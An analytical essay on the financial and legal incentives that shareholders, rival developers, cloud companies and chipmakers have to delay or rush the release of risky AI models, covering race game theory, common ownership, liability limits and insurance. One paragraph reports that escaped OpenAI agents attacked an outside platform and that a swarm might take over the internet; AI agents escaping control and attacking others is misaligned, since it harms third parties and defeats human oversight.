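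Suppose the harm would wipe out the company, so that L is the full $1,500 billion. The shareholder should favour the delay only if it removes more than a 4% chance of ruin. If three months of extra work removes a 1% chance, p × L is $15 billion, which is $45 billion less than the delay costs, so the shareholder should prefer to release. Most people would think a 1% chance of such a disaster an excellent reason to wait three months, particularly if it also hurt other people.

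To check whether 4% is realistic, suppose the developer has an even chance of leading the industry or trailing, and will be worth $2,500 billion if it leads and $500 billion if it trails. The average is $1,500 billion, and each percentage point on the chance of leading is worth $20 billion. The delay therefore costs $60 billion, or 4%, if it lowers that chance from 50% to 47%. Prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about as much after its third-quarter revenue.

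Short delays are much cheaper. If the cost were proportional to the length of the delay, two weeks would cost about $9 billion, and the shareholder should accept that to remove a 0.6% chance of ruin. The actual cost is probably lower, since few rivals can take the lead that quickly. A self-interested investor might therefore readily agree to a short delay for a known repair but resist an open-ended one.

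Another argument is that C is small, or even negative, for a company with a reputation for care. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which recruits and sometimes customers choose the developer with better safety practices, and rivals copy those practices to keep up. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a good part of its lead for its mission. The company still became one of the most valuable in the world, so it evidently survived these sacrifices. But Amodei is describing his own company's record, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would be worth if it had never made those sacrifices. Google may be a more informative example. It released its first chatbot several months after ChatGPT and is still among the leading developers.

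### The race as a game

So far the rival has stood still. Now suppose that two developers, A and B, each have a model ready and must each decide whether to release it or wait three months. Two things affect their owners:

- If one company waits and the other releases, $60 billion of value moves from the first to the second.
- Each early release costs the owners of both companies $25 billion in expected losses, because a serious accident could bring the industry-wide backlash that Anthropic warned its investors about.

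The table shows the resulting changes in value, in billions of dollars. The figures are again illustrative.

| | B waits | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A waits** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −85, B: +35 |
| **A releases** | A: +35, B: −85 | A: −50, B: −50 |

If B waits, A's owners gain $35 billion by releasing. If B releases, A's owners lose $50 billion by releasing too and $85 billion by waiting. They are better off releasing in either case, and so are B's owners. Both companies therefore release, and each company's owners lose $50 billion, although they would all have been better off if both companies had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

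A bad enough safety finding can change the outcome. If an early release would cost the company's own owners more than $60 billion, they should want to wait whatever the rival does. Below that level, a worse finding makes the joint outcome worse without changing anybody's decision.

Real developers release models every few months, which gives them more room to cooperate. A company can hold back this time, expecting its rival to do the same next time, and stop holding back if the rival doesn't. This works only if each company can see what the other is doing and cares enough about future rounds. A developer that believes its next model may settle the race has little reason to care about later rounds.

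### How large a lead has to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, so safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is the chance that its AI causes no disaster.

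A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team wins safely, its payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team does not mind who wins safely when e is 0, but considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose two teams can see each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake by choosing a level just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. Overtaking gives it a higher payoff whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

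With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or below, the leader can choose to be completely safe.

The paper also found that adding more teams can increase the danger. Less obviously, the danger can also increase when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that can see a rival is only just ahead knows that skimping slightly on safety would be enough to win. This poses a slight problem for government testers, because when they publicly report that a model is dangerously capable, rivals also learn how good it is.

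The model is very simple. It has a single race with a single prize, while actual developers sell a series of products and the loser keeps its customers, so its probabilities should not be taken as forecasts. The relationship between the lead and enmity is still useful, because enmity has a fairly natural meaning for investors. It measures how much they lose if somebody else's company wins, which is a lot for a person who owns shares in only one developer.

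### Slowing down together

The game suggests that a developer's owners could sincerely support an industry-wide slowdown while opposing one by their company alone. Anthropic's public position is close to this.

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI began to speed up its own development around the summer, and the escaped OpenAI agents attacked an outside platform in July. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. Now, he thinks, even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

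He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

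Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Only the second and third would slow the development of its models, and both depend on other people. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Coordination removes the part of C in the decision rule that comes from falling behind rivals. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as taking the same position.

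The newsletter Memorandum reports that in February 2026 Anthropic replaced a pledge to stop with a "dual condition", under which it would consider pausing only if it was at the frontier and the catastrophic risk was material. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that a lone pause would not make the world safer if less careful developers carried on. Memorandum remarks that participants in every arms race have said something similar. The argument could still be right, and *Racing to the Precipice* gives some support to the first condition, since a developer with a comfortable lead can take more precautions. But rivals can apply the same reasoning to Anthropic, in which case no developer would stop.

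In his second essay, in November, Amodei proposed legislation that included speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law would directly change the two companies' incentives, because neither could gain by releasing while the other waited.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for pacing it, and was preparing to list its shares while advertising a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that froze every developer in place would suit the company in front, but it may also suit the others. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind, both backed the proposal, and a developer in second place has good reason to fear a leader whose AI is starting to improve itself.

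Even a joint slowdown would lower a company's value, so the zero in the payoff table understates the loss. If all of a company's future profits arrived three months late and investors wanted a 12% annual return, its value would fall by about 2.8%, or $42 billion for a company worth $1,500 billion. Existing models would keep selling, so the real loss should be smaller. But if joint waiting cost each company's owners $42 billion and joint release cost them $50 billion, they would be only $8 billion better off with the slowdown and might not put much effort into getting one.

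AI-related shares fell on the Monday after the September essay. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Randall quotes, doubted that investors would mind the calls for a slowdown unless the companies stopped training models or buying computing power, and said "that's not what they're saying."

### Investors who own several rivals

An investor with equal stakes in A and B, by contrast, should want each company to wait even if the other releases. The $60 billion that moves between the companies doesn't change the total value of this investor's holdings. The investor loses nothing if both companies wait, but the companies' combined loss is $50 billion if one releases and $100 billion if both do. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, this investor's enmity is close to zero.

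Economists call this common ownership. In the usual model, a manager maximises the company's own profit plus κ times its rival's profit, where κ reflects how much of the rival the company's shareholders also own. In the payoff table, A's release gains A's owners $35 billion and costs B's owners $85 billion, so A's manager should wait if κ is more than 35/85, or about 0.41.

The best-known evidence on common ownership comes from airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) estimated that US airfares were 3% to 7% higher because the same large funds owned shares in competing carriers. Higher fares are bad for passengers, but we would expect them if common owners soften competition, and someone worried about AI safety might want softer competition among AI developers.

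Other economists dispute the finding. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) reanalysed the airline data and concluded that the correlation came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, and not from who owned them. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson (2021) tested the theory on breakfast cereal and found that prices were more consistent with companies maximising their own profits than with companies giving weight to their rivals' profits.

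Critics also ask how the effect works, since index funds do not discuss fares with airlines. Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Schmalz (2023) answer that where common ownership is greater, managers' pay depends less on their own company's performance, so they have less reason to compete hard. This mechanism does not fit AI developers especially well, because their founders have enormous stakes in their own companies and some have strong views about who should win.

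The closest parallel may be drug startups. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor, 2023) found that venture investors with stakes in competing startups tended to hold back projects at the ones that were lagging. This is evidence that common owners can slow research, but these investors did so to avoid duplicated work, and they did not hold back the leader. An investor who did the same with AI developers would reduce the number of competitors without delaying the most dangerous model.

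Plenty of investors do own more than one developer:

- Google reportedly owns about 14% of Anthropic, according to the website The State of AI. It also bought into SpaceX in 2015.
- Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing partner, agreed in 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Amazon, Anthropic's long-standing partner, agreed in 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.
- Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Randall reported in September that it was discussing up to $10 billion more for Anthropic's listing.
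- MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has put money into the same three.
- Index funds own Alphabet and Meta, and buy newly listed developers as the indexes admit them.

But it is unclear whether any of them has both the motive and the means to slow the race. Google's stake gives it a κ of about 0.14 towards Anthropic if the two AI businesses are equally valuable, well short of 0.41. On the illustrative figures, Google would gain $35 billion by releasing its own model early and lose about $12 billion through its Anthropic shares. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have roughly the right mix of shares, but they also sell computing or chips to the competing developers. And Anthropic states in its prospectus that its strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares.

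Altman has said in a court filing that OpenAI would cut off investors' access to confidential information if they made non-passive investments in its competitors. Investors with such stakes in both OpenAI and a competitor may therefore be among the last to hear of a reason for a delay, even though they may want one more than anyone else.

Index funds have the purest form of the motive because they own a little of everything, but acting on it would be legally risky. In 2024, Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in 2025. A fund manager who asked several AI developers to hold back their models at the same time would risk a similar lawsuit.

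## How much of the harm falls on shareholders

In the worked example, shareholders could lose at most the $1,500 billion their company was worth. The harm to everyone else has no such limit. Suppose it comes to $10,000 billion. The US transport department values preventing one death at about $13 million, so this is roughly equivalent to 750,000 deaths with no damage to property.

The victims could sue, but because shareholders have limited liability, they could collect only from the company's assets, not from its shareholders' houses and savings. If a court ordered the developer to pay $10 trillion, its owners would lose at most $1.5 trillion and the victims would bear at least $8.5 trillion themselves.

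In practice the victims would probably get much less than $1,500 billion, even if shareholders lost everything. Most of an AI developer's value is expected future profits, which disappear if the company collapses. Anthropic's cash before its listing was less than a tenth of its market value after its first day of trading.

### Injurers who cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment proof". Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyzes how such defendants behave. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident with a $100,000 liability exactly like one with a $30,000 liability, because they would lose $30,000 either way.

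Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident, and h the harm it would do. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × h

But if the injurer has assets of y, which are less than h, and has to pay for any harm it causes, it will minimise

x + p(x) × y

A company that could cause more harm than its assets can cover takes too little care, and if its assets are small enough it takes none. It may also do things it should not do at all. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

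This formula assumes strict liability, under which an injurer pays even if it was careful. American law mostly requires victims to prove negligence, so a company that took reasonable care pays nothing. Shavell shows that this gives a company that couldn't pay for all the harm it caused a stronger reason to be careful. Suppose again that three months of work would cut the chance of disaster from 5% to 4%. Under strict liability, the delay saves shareholders 1% of the company's value, or $15 billion. If a court would accept the delay as reasonable care, shareholders save the full 5%, or $75 billion, which is more than the $60 billion the delay costs.

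Victims also have to prove that the negligence caused their injuries. The extra work would have made no difference in four out of five of these disasters, and a developer that could show this would escape liability even though it released early. The expected saving then falls back to $15 billion.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, applied the judgment-proof argument to AI in an essay for Noema. If an AI system killed a million people, compensation would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Past that point, the developer has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* says that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for compensation to be feasible.

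He proposes charging developers for these disasters in advance, through punitive damages in near misses. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing the $10,000 billion disaster. The expected harm for which victims could not recover damages is 1% of $8,500 billion, or $85 billion. If the release also has a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident of a similar type, a court could add $425 billion in punitive damages after that accident, so that the developer's expected payments would cover all the expected harm.

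Punitive damages this large would need a change in the law. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so under current law an award of $425 billion would require a "small" accident that did at least $47 billion of harm. The approach also depends on near misses being fairly common. If the smaller accident had only a 5% chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be $1,700 billion, more than the company is worth. Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability works poorly against dangers that are unlikely to produce warning shots.

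### Two thresholds

As before, shareholders should favour the three-month delay only if it removes more than a 4% chance of disaster. Someone who counted all the harm would favour it if it removed more than a 0.6% chance, because the delay's $60 billion cost is 0.6% of the $10,000 billion total harm.

| Chance of disaster that the delay removes | Expected saving to shareholders | Expected saving, counting all harm | Who should want the delay, at a cost of $60 billion |
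| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3% | $4.5 billion | $30 billion | Nobody |
| 1% | $15 billion | $100 billion | Everyone except shareholders |
| 3% | $45 billion | $300 billion | Everyone except shareholders |
| 5% | $75 billion | $500 billion | Everyone |

Between 0.6% and 4%, releasing the model is good for its owners but bad for the world, even if the owners believe everything in the test report.

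The gap is wider at smaller companies. If a developer is worth $50 billion and a delay costs it 4% of its value, or $2 billion, its shareholders' threshold is still 4%, but the threshold counting all harm is only 0.02%. So one good effect of the leading developers' high valuations is that their owners have more to lose.

The 0.6% figure makes some simplifications:

- It treats the whole $60 billion as a loss to society. In the race between two developers, that money went to the rival. If most of it does, society loses much less than $60 billion from the delay and should accept it to remove an even smaller risk.
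- It ignores users, who would have to wait three months for a better model. This could matter a lot. William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that American innovators captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. For the threshold counting all harm to rise to 4%, the delay would have to cost society $400 billion, or more than 1% of world output over those three months. That seems high for one model when people can still use older and rival ones, but it may not be for a model that greatly speeds up medical research.
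- It assumes that the delay prevents the disaster. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, waiting may achieve little.

Human extinction is different because limited liability protects shareholders' savings but not their lives. If the disaster would kill everyone, and each shareholder's life is valued at the same $13 million, someone with $100,000 of shares should accept the $4,000 loss from the delay to remove a 0.03% chance of dying. On these figures, anyone with less than about $4.3 million in the company should want the delay if it removes a 1% chance of extinction. Most individual shareholders therefore have a selfish reason to be cautious about extinction. A founder with billions in shares would lose more money from the delay, but presumably also values their own life at more than $13 million.

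### Shareholders who own the whole market

A pension fund that owns a little of every listed company also loses money when outsiders are harmed, because it owns shares in some of them. Suppose $3,000 billion of the $10,000 billion fell on other listed companies. Shareholders would then lose $4,500 billion in total, and such a fund should want the delay if the delay removed more than a 1.3% chance of disaster. If half of the $60 billion also went to other developers in the fund's portfolio, the threshold would fall to 0.7%, close to the threshold when all the harm is counted.

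James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, went to court to argue that directors must take this wider interest into account. He claimed that Meta was increasing its own profits by harming society, for example by making teenagers unhappy, and that this damaged its shareholders' other investments. Institutional investors, who are mostly diversified, owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares. Mark Zuckerberg, who controlled the company with 13.6% of its equity, had very different interests because so much of his wealth was in Meta.

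Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed the case, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). Directors of a Delaware company owe their duties to its shareholders as investors in that company. He thought this so basic that no Delaware court had needed to say it: "Fish don't talk about water." He agreed that a company can profit from pollution if no law makes it pay for the damage, but he did not think company law was the right remedy. If Delaware imposed strict rules about harm to outsiders, companies that objected could incorporate in another state. This is a realistic worry, since SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla.

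*Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) explains that a board may still choose to avoid harming outsiders, and that the courts will generally respect its decision. Shareholders cannot compel a board to avoid such harm. Laster added that a company could write a duty to diversified investors into its charter. No frontier developer seems to have done this, although Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against other interests. A fund that wants a delay for the sake of its other investments therefore has to persuade the board or outvote it.

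### What insurers cover

Insurance could in principle close the gap. An insurer that had promised to pay the full $10,000 billion would charge the developer for the full risk, and would charge less if waiting reduced that risk.

But a company that could never pay for all the harm has little reason to buy such a policy. If Shavell's defendant with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that other people would otherwise have borne. For the developer in the example, the share would be 85%. Governments could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell found that this might make companies less careful if insurers cannot tell how careful each company is. To set the price, an insurer would need something like the government's test results.

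In any case, nobody sells insurance on this scale. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think businesses could buy AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate. But they think insuring against biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure or loss of control over AI will require new institutions, possibly with government backing.

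Insurance coverage for ordinary AI losses is unclear. Most insurers' policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Others now exclude it. Lucas (2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most clients had not checked their policies.

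These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but developers may bear some of the cost. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover somebody else's losses without a limit. Its insurance also did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, even though that amount is only one-thousandth of the value of the company in the example. Anthropic's shareholders can easily afford a loss of that size.

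*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes copying the nuclear industry's liability rules, with strict liability up to a cap and compulsory insurance. Developers' assets already limit what they can pay, so a cap well above those assets, backed by the compulsory insurance, would make them pay for more of the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) suggests that the major developers should share a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly, which would give each a financial reason to care whether the others were reckless. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer, but he also concludes that such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless the government requires it.

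### What an official finding changes

Now suppose government testers report that the model is dangerous. The report may persuade shareholders that the disaster is more likely, but if the disaster would bankrupt the developer anyway, their loss from it would still be $1,500 billion.

A written finding matters more for accidents whose damages the company can afford to pay. Victims who sue for negligence have to show that the danger was foreseeable, and the finding would give them a dated government document describing it. If the testers had also recommended a two-week repair, the victims could argue that the repair would have prevented their injuries. Releasing the model anyway might look reckless, which could also lead to punitive damages.

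The finding might also expose the directors to personal liability. Under *Caremark* (1996) and later cases, directors of Delaware companies have a duty of oversight. Shareholders can sue directors who made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting major risks to the board, or who had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

Courts usually dismissed these suits until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died after eating Blue Bell ice cream contaminated with listeria. Managers had repeatedly received positive tests for the bacteria, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about food safety, and its minutes recorded no discussion of the tests. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed. In 2021, a lower court did the same for shareholders suing Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no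 committee responsible for aircraft safety, and according to the complaint it had treated the first crash largely as a public-relations problem.

An AI developer's shareholders could bring a similar case if a model caused a disaster after an official warning. They would first ask to see the board's minutes and papers. If the warning never reached the directors, that would suggest the company had no proper reporting system. If the directors received it but never discussed it, that would suggest they ignored it.

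But directors can protect themselves fairly easily. They can read the report, discuss it for an afternoon, ask for some extra safeguards, record all this in the minutes and then approve the release. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess decisions that directors made honestly and with adequate information, even if the results were terrible. So the duty of oversight gives a company good reason to show its board the warning, but not necessarily to delay the model.

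### Why oversight suits are hard to win

The judge in *Caremark* called directors' liability for failing to oversee their company "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. Courts also distinguish between breaking the law and taking a bad business risk. After Russian hackers used SolarWinds' software to attack its customers, shareholders sued the directors for neglecting cybersecurity. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the directors knowingly let the company break the law.

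Releasing a model against CAISI's advice is also legal. California's SB 53 may give shareholders a better argument, because it requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. If directors knowingly approved a release that broke the company's framework, they would be approving a violation of state law, and Delaware's business judgment rule does not protect that decision.

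Even when a suit succeeds, the money goes to the company, because the shareholders are suing on its behalf. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. That is about 0.4% of the $60 billion that the delay would cost in the example. In Texas, where SpaceX is now based, a 2025 law lets a listed company block these suits by anyone who owns less than 3% of its shares. At a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth $45 billion.

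### Losses short of catastrophe

Boeing's shareholders lost far more from the 20-month grounding of the 737 MAX, which cost the company about $20 billion, more than 80 times the settlement.

Limited liability makes no difference to losses the company can pay. An AI developer might have to withdraw a faulty model, compensate customers and lose some of them. Suppose a flaw has a 50% chance of causing a $20 billion loss of this kind, and a two-week delay would allow the developer to fix it. The delay costs about $9 billion and saves an expected $10 billion, so shareholders should want to wait, even if they care about nobody else.

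Fines are a weaker incentive. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for a company with revenue of $68 billion. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

Shareholders' losses also depend on who is harmed. Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott (1993) found that companies accused of fraud lost far more market value than the legal penalties could explain, apparently because their reputations suffered. But when Karpoff, Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) studied companies accused of breaking environmental laws, the losses roughly equaled the penalties. Customers tend to leave a company that cheats them but stay with one whose pollution harms other people.

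Trout makes a similar distinction in his 2025 article, arguing that market forces do more to prevent accidents that hurt a company's customers than accidents that hurt outsiders. If an AI agent deletes a customer's database, the developer will probably lose that customer. But customers who use the same model for accounting have much less reason to leave if it helps a stranger attack a water company. Attacks like this are among the main dangers that government testers look for.

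## What cloud companies and chipmakers gain or lose from a release

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of at least one leading developer and also do business with it. An ordinary shareholder who wants a release would still want it with twice as many shares, because doubling the stake doubles both the possible gain and the possible loss. But for these strategic investors, the size of the stake can decide whether they want a model released or delayed, because they also earn money as suppliers and may lose money as competitors.

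### Stake, computing and competing products

Compare releasing a model now with releasing it three months later. A strategic investor's gain from the earlier release is

s × ΔV + m × ΔS + ΔR

- s is the share of the developer that the investor owns, and ΔV is what the earlier release adds to the developer's value.
- m is the investor's profit on each dollar of computing, and ΔS is the extra computing that the developer buys from it.
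- ΔR is the change in the value of the investor's other businesses, especially products that compete with the developer's.

The developer in the earlier example is worth $1,500 billion. Waiting would cost it $60 billion but remove a 1% chance of a disaster that wipes it out, a benefit worth $15 billion. Releasing now therefore makes it worth $45 billion more than waiting would. The other figures in these examples are illustrative too.

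**A cloud company** owns 15% of this developer, so its stake gains $6.75 billion from the early release.

The cloud company also sells more computing. Suppose the developer buys an extra $6 billion if it releases now, but a disaster would end the $100 billion that remains on its contract. If the expected increase in sales is then $5 billion, a 30% margin would make the expected profit $1.5 billion. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, made an operating profit of $17.77 billion on sales of $45.98 billion in the third quarter, a margin of 39%, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). The largest AI customers can probably bargain for lower prices, which would reduce that margin.

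Finally, the cloud company sells its own AI models. If the developer waited, $60 billion of value would move to the developer's rivals, and a tenth of that would go to the cloud company. The early release therefore costs the cloud company $6 billion.

The total is $2.25 billion, so the cloud company should want the release. But it should prefer a delay if any one of these things changed:

- It owned less than 10% of the developer.
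- Its own models would take more than about 14% of the value that moved to rivals.
- The delay removed more than a 1.9% chance of disaster. An ordinary shareholder's threshold is 4%.

If the cloud company's own models would take more than 18%, it should want a delay even if the developer's model were perfectly safe. It would then have a reason to exaggerate its warnings, which makes them harder to interpret.

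**A chipmaker** owns 2% of the developer and has no competing model. Its stake gains $0.9 billion from the early release. The developer also orders $6 billion more chips, which at a profit of 75% is worth $4.5 billion. (Nvidia's gross margin last quarter was 74.8%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).)

But the developer takes some of its new customers from rivals, which also buy chips. If those rivals order $5 billion less, the chipmaker loses $3.75 billion of profit. A disaster might also lead governments to stop data centre construction. If that would cost the chipmaker $500 billion in future profit, a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of $5 billion.

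| Effect of releasing now, in billions of dollars | Cloud company | Chipmaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stake in the developer | +6.75 | +0.9 |
| Computing or chips sold to the developer | +1.5 | +4.5 |
| Other businesses | −6 | −8.75 |
| Total | +2.25 | −3.35 |
| Prefers a delay if it removes a chance of disaster above | 1.9% | 0.4% |

The chipmaker should want this developer to wait, because it gains little when one customer gets ahead of another and could lose a lot from a backlash against all of them. A cloud company that expected the same backlash would also want a delay at a lower level of risk.

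The answer reverses if every developer has to wait, because then no rival buys the chips that a delayed developer doesn't. Suppose total orders fell by $40 billion, a bit more than a third of the $107.6 billion of data-centre products Nvidia sold last quarter. The chipmaker would lose $30 billion of profit and should oppose the delay unless it reduced the chance of disaster by nearly 6 percentage points. So a chipmaker might sincerely support caution at one company and still lobby against a general slowdown.

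### What the four companies own and sell

Anthropic's listing made these relationships much easier to study. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports the ownership stakes Anthropic disclosed, and Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) lists the minimum amounts the company must spend with its cloud suppliers. OpenAI has published no prospectus, so its figures are less certain. Some come from AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of announced contracts.

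| Company | Investment in Anthropic | Investment in OpenAI | Computing contracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 14.7% at the listing, or 23.8% if it converts all its notes | Up to $50 billion agreed in 2026 | Anthropic: at least $110 billion to 2036. OpenAI: about $138 billion |
| Google | 13.7% at the listing | None known | Anthropic: at least $121.3 billion to 2033 |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion agreed in 2025, plus shares bought at the listing | About 27% in October 2025, since diluted | OpenAI: $250 billion. Anthropic: at least $44.9 billion to 2033 |
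| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion agreed in 2025, and $10 billion at the listing | $30 billion agreed in 2026 | Sells chips, mostly through cloud companies |

News reports give at least three different figures for Amazon's investment in Anthropic. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) put it at some $8 billion, with up to $25 billion more committed. Two days later, *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) put it at "at least $13 billion". Amazon's quarterly report, as described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), explains the difference. By the end of 2025, Amazon had put $8 billion into convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. It added $5 billion in each of two successive funding rounds in the second quarter of 2026, bringing the total to $18 billion on 30 June, with $15 billion still available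 to Anthropic under the agreement.

The stake is now worth far more than that. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that Amazon valued it at $238.7 billion on 30 September. Increases in this value count towards Amazon's reported profit. They added $16.8 billion before tax in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

Amazon's stake in Anthropic matters much more to it than the computing it sells Anthropic. A 4% fall from the stake's September value would cost Amazon $9.5 billion. Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon averages $11 billion a year, so at a 30% margin Amazon earns about $0.8 billion from it in three months. A delay would not put most of that at risk, because it is part of Anthropic's fixed commitments. If Anthropic freed up some machines, Amazon could probably rent them to somebody else. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October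 that customers take new capacity almost as fast as the company installs it (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*).

Google's stake in Anthropic is almost as large as the cloud company's stake in the example, but its Gemini models are among Anthropic's main competitors. If Gemini picked up a fifth of the $60 billion that a delayed developer lost, Google would gain $12 billion from Gemini and lose about $8 billion on its Anthropic shares. So Google may well be better off when Anthropic delays a release, whatever the safety tests found.

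Of the four companies, Microsoft probably has the clearest commercial reason to want a particular developer, OpenAI, to release on time. It has built much of its Copilot range of AI assistants on OpenAI's models, so a better OpenAI model improves Microsoft's own products. It also earns money from its OpenAI shares and from selling OpenAI computing.

Nvidia has recently become a large investor in AI companies as well as a supplier. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, quotes an analyst who calls Nvidia "double exposed" to a slowdown, since it would lose both chip sales and the value of its shares in those companies.

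### Investments that return as sales

In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later. In the same deal, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years (Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026)). At that rate, Amazon's first $5 billion would return to it as sales in about six months.

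When a developer spends a supplier's investment on that supplier's products, the shares cost the supplier less than their stated price. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion and the developer spends all of it on the cloud company's computing. If the cloud company's margin is 30%, providing that computing costs it $3.5 billion, so it has in effect paid $3.5 billion for $5 billion of shares. A chipmaker with a 75% margin would in effect have paid $1.25 billion. The discount is smaller if the developer would have bought the products anyway, or if the supplier could have sold them to another customer.

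The sums can also be large compared with the original investment. OpenAI's costs for 2025 reportedly included close to $17 billion for Microsoft, more than the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had committed to invest since 2019.

Some deals involve no cash. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with chips under a lease, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes as rent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying. Broadcom has therefore lent Anthropic the money to rent its chips, and will lose a great deal if Anthropic fails.

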